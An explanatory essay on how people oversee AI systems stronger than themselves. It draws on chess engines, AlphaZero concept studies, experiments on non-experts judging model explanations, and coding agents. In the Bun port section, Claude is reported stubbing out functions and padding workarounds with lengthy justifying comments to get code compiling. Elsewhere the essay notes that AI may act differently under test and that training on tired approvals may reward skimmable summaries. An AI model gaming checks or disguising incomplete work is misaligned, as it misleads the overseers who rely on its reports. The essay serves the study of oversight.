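Letting engines play both sides is more informative. An experimenter could start a few hundred games from the queen move and a few hundred from the capture, then compare White's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. With n games for each move, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is at most 0.5 × √(2/n). For 200 games each, this is 0.05, so a gap of 20 percentage points would be clear. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 20,000 games for each move, which is feasible with fast games if the engines vary their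 play enough for the games to differ.

Players can also compare engines, although agreement is less convincing if the engines share a weakness. For positions with up to seven pieces, players can check whether an engine's evaluation is right by using tablebases, which record the correct result of every such position.

Finally, players can rely on an engine's record. Chess ratings turn past results into predictions: a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

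1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, which is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points. Nobody needs to understand any of the stronger player's moves to confirm this figure. But it describes whole games, and an engine that wins nine games in ten may still be wrong about the move on the screen.

These methods work because the rules of chess never change, a trial takes little time or computing power, and everyone agrees on the result. The same position can also be replayed many times. A government that takes an AI system's advice on pensions gets one trial, waits decades for the outcome, and never sees what the rejected policy would have done. Even a quick and clear result may come too late if the first failure does serious damage. Past results also predict little once conditions change. Finally, there is no reason to expect a chess engine to play differently during a test, but overseers cannot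 assume that every AI system will behave the same in testing as in use.

### Whether the human still adds strength

Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults an engine but chooses the moves. These teams, often called centaurs, did well at first. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer, in a match played over many months.

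The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared such teams with engines playing alone in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse 850 performances from tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that allowed any mixture of people and computers, and 849 by engines alone from the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. The results suggest that people were contributing something in those years, although agreement with a later engine is only an indirect measure of strength.

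Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the federation's 32nd world championship, describes a 2017 position in which he knew better than the engines, and gives the full analysis in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). On move 12 he put his bishop on d3. Engines had rejected the move because Black can chase a white knight to the edge of the board and trap it there with a pawn. But White then sacrifices the bishop for a pawn beside Black's king, and the attack wins by force.

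Edwards found that an engine's evaluation could stay wrong for days. When he entered the position after the bishop sacrifice and made the engine analyse from there, it confirmed that White was winning. He had written a book about this kind of sacrifice, so he could judge the evaluation independently. He also needed the engine, which could check his idea far more thoroughly than he could. His opponent saw the problem two moves later, avoided the main line and lost anyway.

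Edwards still argued in 2023 that the best players should not leave decisions to their engines, which he thought were weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. He was gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), writing that "everything has changed" with engines based on neural networks. In one game from the world final, he manoeuvred for dozens of moves to make his opponent advance a pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules.

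Draws have become steadily more common in the world finals, as figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show:

| World final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The dip in the 32nd final comes mostly from one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. The other 120 games produced four wins, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts only one of them as an ordinary victory. Edwards won two games, one after his opponent entered the wrong move and the other against the player who lost 13.

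The first 55 results in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final were all draws, according to Uski (2023) in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread. Nine wins followed because a competitor had died. Ten players shared the title. By the federation's 2026 congress, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, and Tani (2026) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that every one was a draw. Organisers have responded by looking for ways to separate the players, including a new scoring system that Nickel (2025) describes in *Not all draws are the same*.

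These figures do not prove that the human adds nothing. If chess is a draw with good play, two excellent teams will draw whether their strength comes from people or machines. Edwards cites the enormous human effort behind the draws and challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish would do as well to prove it. But he also blames the recent poor results of Russian players mainly on sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers, which suggests that hardware matters a great deal. Settling the question would require a match between a strong human-plus-engine team and the same engine on the same hardware, starting from unbalanced positions so that one side has a real chance to win.

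There is better evidence that the human contribution has shrunk. Around 2018, a contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still called the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet. Edwards's own examples of beating the engines predate neural-network engines, and his best attempt against an opponent who had one ended in a draw. People could correct engines when they understood something the engines missed, and there is now much less that people understand and engines miss.

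### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters lacked and tried to teach the grandmasters those ideas. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that positions involving the concept score higher along that direction than other positions.

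To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Write z⁺ for the network's internal numbers at a point in the preferred line, and z⁻ for those at the matching point in a rejected line. The method looks for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for all the pairs. Among the vectors that satisfy this condition, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The result is a candidate for whatever set the good plan apart from the bad ones. Nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

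The researchers tested each candidate concept on a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves in positions typical of the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter, for novelty, tested whether the internal numbers from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than those from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

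Many of the rejected vectors may have represented nothing meaningful, and the student was a neural network rather than a person, so the 97.6 per cent figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. The novelty filter is also limited because it compares games, and grandmasters may understand ideas that rarely appear in the games they play.

Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-phase study. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. Next they studied positions together with AlphaZero's moves and calculated lines. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

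All four grandmasters improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent correct, 25 to 42, 33 to 58 and 38 to 44, and the average rose from 24 to 46 per cent. The first scores also show that seeing the whole board helps little, since even the best of the four disagreed with AlphaZero on most positions and one disagreed on all of them.

The sample is very small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 positions for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single position. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still have improved one time in 16. There was also no control group. The new positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned that the test rewarded surprising moves and begun to avoid the obvious ones. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly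 chosen positions for the same amount of time would show whether the concepts made the difference.

For oversight, the study's scoring method matters even more than its sample size. A grandmaster who learns to choose AlphaZero's moves agrees with it more often, but the study does not show whether the grandmaster can now recognize AlphaZero's mistakes. To test this, the researchers would have to include positions where AlphaZero chooses badly, identified by tablebases or a much stronger engine, and see whether trained players reject those moves more often than untrained ones.

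Still, this remedy changes which examples people see rather than how they are displayed. The grandmasters studied the kinds of moves and lines that engines have always shown, but grouped by an idea the players did not yet have. Bainbridge proposed adapting the computer's methods to its operator, whereas here AlphaZero's methods stay the same and the overseer learns more. The approach depends on experts being close enough to the machine's level to learn from examples, and on the gap not widening while they study.

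*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) later examined how far human and machine understanding of chess may differ, using a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may organise the game in ways that have no human name, or they may hold the familiar concepts in a form that the tests could not detect. In the first case, grandmasters have more to learn from the network, but the material will also be harder to teach.

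## Non-experts judging AI answers to examination problems

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were among the strongest players in the world. Most people who ask an AI model a hard question are much further behind the model, and could not have answered the question themselves. Examination problems are a good way to study how such people judge AI answers, because the examiners know the right answers.

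### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Advanced, the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 that lets users read its whole chain of thought.

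Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer, and a second also saw R1's full chain of thought. A third saw a summary of the chain of thought, which is closer to what the large AI companies show their users. The last two groups saw arguments about R1's answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the fact. One of these groups saw only an argument that the answer was right, while the other saw arguments for and against it, as in a debate.

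One problem asked for the value of this integral and gave four options:

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. In its chain of thought, it paired each x with −x, which makes the exponential cancel, and then integrated by parts. R1 had made no mistakes, so the argument against its answer only listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as a wrong sign that would lead to one of the other options.

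### Whether the explanations only persuaded

The table gives the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report, with d′ calculated from them.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 53.1% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 57.5% |
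| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They recommend showing arguments for and against, which they call the only condition that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

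Their figures for the chain of thought do not fit this conclusion. Participants who saw it accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Another table gives slightly different numbers, with acceptance of right answers rising from 60.9 to 76.0 per cent, which implies that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53 to 55 per cent. If the chain of thought had only persuaded people, as it did the hypothetical reviewer Ines, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen much more.

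People also told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the chain of thought as with the two-sided arguments, with about 60 per cent of judgements correct in both conditions and nearly the same d′. The main difference was that people accepted answers less readily with the two-sided arguments, which is a reason to prefer them where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. The one-sided argument comes closest to the paper's description because people accepted wrong answers most often with it, but it increased acceptance of right answers considerably more than acceptance of wrong ones.

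The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. All four kinds of explanation reduced it: false trust was 47.3 per cent with the answer alone, 41.9 per cent with the chain of thought and 40.9 per cent with the two-sided arguments. According to the paper's introduction, however, chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

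None of these differences is reliable, because each condition produced only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues compared every other condition with the two-sided arguments, so they never tested the chain of thought against the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a difference in d′ between those two conditions of 0.42, with a standard error of 0.26, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

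The evidence for the two-sided arguments is not much stronger. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between problems, people who saw only the answer had 28 per cent lower odds of judging it correctly than people who saw both arguments (p = 0.032). But the simple difference in accuracy was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The paper does not explain why the two analyses disagree. People who saw only the favourable argument were significantly more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw both (p = 0.017). There was no significant difference between the chain of thought and the two-sided arguments in accuracy or in how often people accepted correct or wrong answers.

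The experiment leaves open whether a chain of thought helps non-experts, but it gives little reason to think that it harms them. The non-experts judged badly in every condition. Even with the best displays, only about 60 per cent of their judgements were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The students who chose plans for unmanned vehicles reached a d′ of about 2.1 with the fullest display, but they had read messages that settled which plan was right, and the high-school graduates were given nothing comparable.

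### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it given more time, or could not solve the problem. Judgements on problems that participants said they could not solve are the most relevant to overseers who cannot work out the answer themselves. Of these judgements, 46.7 per cent were correct with the answer alone, 51.2 per cent with the favourable argument, 56.7 per cent with both arguments, 57.0 per cent with the summary and 58.9 per cent with the chain of thought.

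Palod and colleagues say that two-sided arguments help most when users are not confident that they can solve the problem. This held for problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, where accuracy was 64.0 per cent with both arguments, 61.7 per cent with the chain of thought and 47.4 per cent with the answer alone. But on problems they could not solve at all, the chain of thought led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower false trust than the two-sided arguments.

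People who said they knew the solution were most accurate with no explanation. Their accuracy was 80.0 per cent with the answer alone, 63.6 with the chain of thought and 61.5 with both arguments. An explanation may distract people who already have a solution to compare the answer with, or make them doubt a correct opinion. However, there were few such judgements, and different people made them in each condition.

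The most worrying result concerns the explanations that people liked. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts for the chain of thought:

| Participant's opinion of the chain of thought | Judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
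|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 113 | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 87 | 53% | 22% |

When participants found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, and their d′ was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 when they did not find it helpful. "Persuasive but not informative" fairly describes the chains of thought they found helpful. But participants gave their opinion of the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

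Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83.0 per cent of the time and the chain of thought 56.5 per cent. They thought the argument best explained R1's reasoning, but V3 had written it from the problem and the answer alone, without seeing that reasoning.

Nobody knows what, if anything, participants picked up from the chains of thought. R1's reasoning often includes doubts and restarts, and a reader who doesn't understand the physics may still notice these signs of difficulty. If this explains the benefit, the benefit would disappear with a model that writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

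### Earlier experiments on explanations

Researchers had been testing explanations of AI advice for years before models wrote chains of thought. In those experiments, a model typically classified something or predicted a number, and the explanation showed which features had influenced it most. In a well-known 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of texts and solved logical reasoning problems. Palod and colleagues describe the study as finding that explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was correct.

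In another of these experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people predict apartment prices with help from a model that showed the importance of each feature. The explanations did not produce complementary performance, in which a person and a model together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Complementary performance is a natural goal for human oversight, since there is little reason to include a person who adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

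*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collected 29 such results. In 21 of them, people and model together did not outperform both people alone and the model alone, even with explanations. In three more, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, they did, but they also did when people saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. Explanations seemed to make the difference in only the remaining five.

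Some experiments reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those experiments the model alone did much better than people alone, and also better than people working with the model. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation can produce this result simply by persuading people to defer to the model. They doubt that a person who defers to a superhuman model provides meaningful oversight.

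### The verifiability argument

According to Fok and Weld, the explanation allowed people to check the answer in all five successes. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it does this. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which is useful to an engineer repairing the model but often useless to someone deciding whether a particular answer is right.

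Their main example is a maze. A person must decide whether to believe a model's answer that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the model or solve the maze. If the model draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes the model got wrong, so the pair can do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

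The check works in only one direction, because a path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists. It also depends on the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the model must say which is nearest. Drawing the shortest path to its chosen exit proves that the exit is reachable, but does not show whether either of the other two is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help much, whereas showing the shortest paths to all three exits would.

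By contrast, a model that judges whether a film review is favourable might highlight the words that influenced it most. In Fok and Weld's example, the model highlights praise for the special effects and the theme and calls the review positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person who looks only at the highlights will find the mistake reasonable. A model may also be right for a bad reason, and someone who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer.

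On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, just as it did for checking the factors of 8,051. It matters more when the overseer wants to predict how the model will behave on other occasions.

The integral from JEE-Advanced shows what a checkable explanation could look like. Between −π/2 and π/2, the function x² cos x is never negative and never exceeds 0.55. Dividing it by 1 + eˣ, which is greater than 1, cannot make it larger. The interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area under the curve is less than 0.55 × 3.14, or about 1.7. The four options are roughly 0.47, 4.47, 5.06 and 14.68, so only R1's answer is possible.

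A high-school graduate who knows that an integral is an area could confirm this from a graph without being able to do the integration. Neither R1's chain of thought nor V3's arguments included this check. The check works only because the other options are so far off, and it would not have distinguished 0.47 from 0.48.

Even a good check requires some knowledge. Fok and Weld borrow from research on group problem-solving the condition that members who cannot solve a problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Anyone can recognise a path through a maze, but few people can recognise a correct synthesis of a new drug. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation could settle the answer in advance.

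Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. They imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the model's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would therefore judge the person's strategy rather than the outcome. This seems right as advice to the person, but it means that a sensible overseer of a much better model will accept almost everything, and will catch the model's rare errors only if something makes them easy to check.

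Fok and Weld's argument depends on their informal classification of explanations by whether they allowed people to check the answer. They made this classification knowing how the experiments had turned out. They count a written rationale about a long document as uncheckable in one unsuccessful experiment, and an interactive rationale for a similar task as checkable in a successful one. These classifications may well be correct, but a stricter test would have judges classify the explanations without seeing the results.

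Later experiments fit the argument fairly well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues on answers from language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check a source, and they can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences.

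General warnings have worked less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a test with 400 participants of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly.

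### Which errors readers notice

If readers can catch contradictions, people who know little about a subject should be able to spot some mistakes in a chain of thought. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether somebody's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some chains of thought had no planted errors, while others contradicted themselves, mentioned something that was not in the picture or description, or left out an important step.

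Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the clean chains. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, and the models also had the most trouble with omissions.

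Missing steps are probably harder to notice because nothing on the page is wrong, so readers must already know what a complete argument would contain. They can find a contradiction by comparing two lines, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. Omissions were also the most common type of error when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models.

Confident phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" also lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 40 per cent compared with neutral wording. They did not change how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. The estimate also covers chains without errors, so a confident tone may have made people more reluctant to report any error rather than worse at recognising real ones.

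In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied readers who could easily have solved the problems themselves. They gave 125 university students solutions to school arithmetic problems, with planted errors, as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. These formats showed the same quantity in matching colours and summarised the facts beside the solution. Students judged 73.5 per cent of solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6 per cent with the best format, a diagram that linked each quantity to those calculated from it.

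Those percentages are a poor measure of how well students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90 per cent. But the students also had to say which step contained the error, which they could not do simply by rejecting every solution. They found the right step 66.1 per cent of the time with ordinary text and 85.2 per cent with the diagram. The improvement is probably real, although the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which must be a mistake in at least two of the three cases.

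The result shows that layout can help people who already have the necessary knowledge. It does not suggest that a diagram would have enabled high-school graduates to find an error in university-level physics. Even competent readers failed to locate a third of the errors in plain-text solutions to arithmetic problems meant for children.

### The formats people prefer

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting the reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Fifty participants looked for planted errors in arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, and said which format they liked best.

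| Format | Preferred by | Errors reported in correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

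The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out, but participants using it located only 57.1 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 95.5 per cent for plain step-by-step reasoning. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, more participants (16 of 50) chose the series of smaller problems than any other format, but that format produced the highest rate of false alarms.

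Each participant judged each format only once in the error-finding task, so every percentage is based on about two dozen judgements. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent probably represent two false alarms and five. The gap in locating errors is much too large to dismiss because of the small number of judgements. But participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so what they learned from one may have helped them with the next.

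Ease of reading is an equally poor guide. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked groups of 25 people to rate different accounts of how a model had answered questions about dates and events. R1's original chains of thought averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, lower than summaries, after-the-fact explanations or short accounts generated by a simple algorithm. Participants also found them the most tiring to read. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of text, R1's chains of thought gave the best results for three of them. A developer who makes a chain of thought easier to read may therefore remove what makes it useful to a model.

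Readers may also misunderstand how the parts of a chain of thought are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence at a time from chains of thought about school arithmetic and had the model write the next part again to identify which earlier sentences affected a later one. They gave 80 university graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had affected it. The graduates chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

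In one example, a model calculating how far James runs writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem, though most readers would expect the step to depend on that sentence. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what came next.

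The test is harsher than it looks, because removing a filler phrase may change only the order of a model's points and not its answer, in which case a reader who ignores the phrase has missed little of importance. Levy and colleagues' result concerns faithfulness, not the ability to tell good arithmetic from bad, which these readers surely had. People who read a chain of thought as an account of what caused what will often get the causes wrong, even when they understand every sentence and could have solved the problem themselves.

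## Developers supervising coding agents that produce more than they can read

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software largely on their own. Developers who supervise them may be able to understand and judge any single line of the output, but unlike the readers in those experiments, they often have too much to read in full.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig, and it had grown to 535,496 lines, excluding comments. In May 2026 he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, port it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory-handling mistakes that had been causing crashes and leaks in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at once and writing about 1,300 lines a minute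 at their fastest. Sumner, the only engineer supervising, merged the new version into Bun's main codebase after 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good, but he also reports much that went wrong.

Suppose that a careful reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines of code an hour. This speed is an assumption, but the conclusion would be much the same for a reader several times faster. Reading as much code as the old program contained would take between

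535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours and 535,496 ÷ 200 ≈ 2,680 hours,

or about 33 to 67 weeks of full-time work. The change that Sumner merged actually added 1,009,272 lines, which would take nearly twice as long. A reviewer working at the faster speed for eight hours a day, on all 11 days, would cover 35,200 lines. That is about 7 per cent of the smaller total.

There was too much code to comprehend, but it was not especially hard to understand. Sumner kept the translation so close to the original that, in his view, anyone who understood the Zig could understand the Rust.

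### What Sumner checked instead

Sumner relied mostly on Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run on both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. He merged the port only when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming for himself that the tests were really running.

Sumner also had the agents compare the new code with the old. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that freed memory that another part of the program was still using. Sumner checked that these reviewers were finding real discrepancies, and read a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side.

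Reading a sample works well for mistakes that an agent makes repeatedly. When Claude was told to get the code compiling, it replaced troublesome functions with stubs (empty stand-ins) and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Someone who reads a random 7 per cent of the code has about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.93⁵⁰) of seeing a mistake that occurs in 50 places at least once, but only a 7 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs in a single place.

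By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults introduced by the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a program always runs the code inside an `assert` check. In Rust, the version that users receive leaves out the similar-looking `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One such check contained a step that the program needed, so the test version worked but the released version did not. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have missed this.

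Anyone who happened to read the right line would easily have spotted another fault. Claude had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment describing the new number as a temporary stand-in. The change cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests did not reach that limit, but some real projects did.

Liu (2026), a software developer, argues that tests confirm known behaviour on known paths. They can miss errors that appear when a program handles failures, runs under extreme load, or performs overlapping operations. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch bugs in a million lines of new code when they missed so many in the old code. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the question is fair, because tests that overlooked one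 memory bug will probably overlook another like it.

Sumner answers that Rust's compiler now catches many of these bugs. But the compiler relaxes some of its checks inside blocks that programmers mark as "unsafe", and Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks a week after the merge. The audit, which AI systems carried out, also found functions outside those blocks that were labelled safe but were not. All of this code had passed the tests.

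The results so far are good. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the port since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Nineteen faults in half a million lines is a low rate, although it counts only the faults people have found. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), the notes for a September update, lists at least eight more faults that were new in the first Rust release, but does not specify whether the port caused them. Prisma, a software company that put the port into production, found that it fixed problems the company had been having, but says the translated code still needs review in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

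A port is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Developers who ask an agent for an entirely new program have no old program to compare it with, and the agent often writes the tests too.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

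The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits on the agent, such as a list of files it must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones. They could watch the agent as it worked, and they reviewed the code afterwards.

The developers rarely watched the agents work, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and soon finished. Directing the agents was also a problem. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course would not recover, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

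Most of the oversight therefore happened after the agent had finished, when developers had to read code they had not written. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt that they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. One participant still read and approved every line. Others took shortcuts, each of which rests on an assumption that could have failed in the Bun port:

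| Shortcut | What it assumes | What happened, or could have, in the Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent follows the plan | Claude replaced functions with stubs |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests cover everything that matters | The tests passed with the storage block far too small |
| Skimming code, explanations and summaries | Serious faults look unusual | The faulty `debug_assert!` looked like the original |
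| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | The agent is reliable where the developer cannot check | A developer new to Rust might not know that `debug_assert!` disappears |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". The difficulty was whether he knew enough to judge the code, not how much of it there was to read.

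Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems right given how much code there is. However, interviews only record what developers say they do, so they can't establish how many faults the shortcuts let through. Agents have also become much more capable since the summer of 2025, and developers now give them longer tasks, which are harder to watch and review.

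### Whether people can see into the loop

A common safeguard for AI agents is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves or rejects the agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this arrangement tends to undermine itself. An agent generates plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them and repeatedly asks for permission to continue, so users get tired and approve without looking. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake.

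The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train or evaluate agents using people's approvals, approvals from tired users count as successes. Training may then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This would make the display a steadily worse basis for judgement, even if no one intended it.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can see what is happening without relying on the agent's own account. Sumner partly met this condition. He had read only some of the code, but the compiler, the tests and the original program gave him evidence that did not depend on Claude's description. An overseer with only the agent's explanation would not have met the condition, however detailed the explanation was.

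The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them has weaker support. Much of the evidence comes from self-reports or from other kinds of work. For example, the paper cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is little evidence of whether a developer can still find a bug. Passi also co-wrote the interview study that the paper uses as evidence, so the two are not fully independent.

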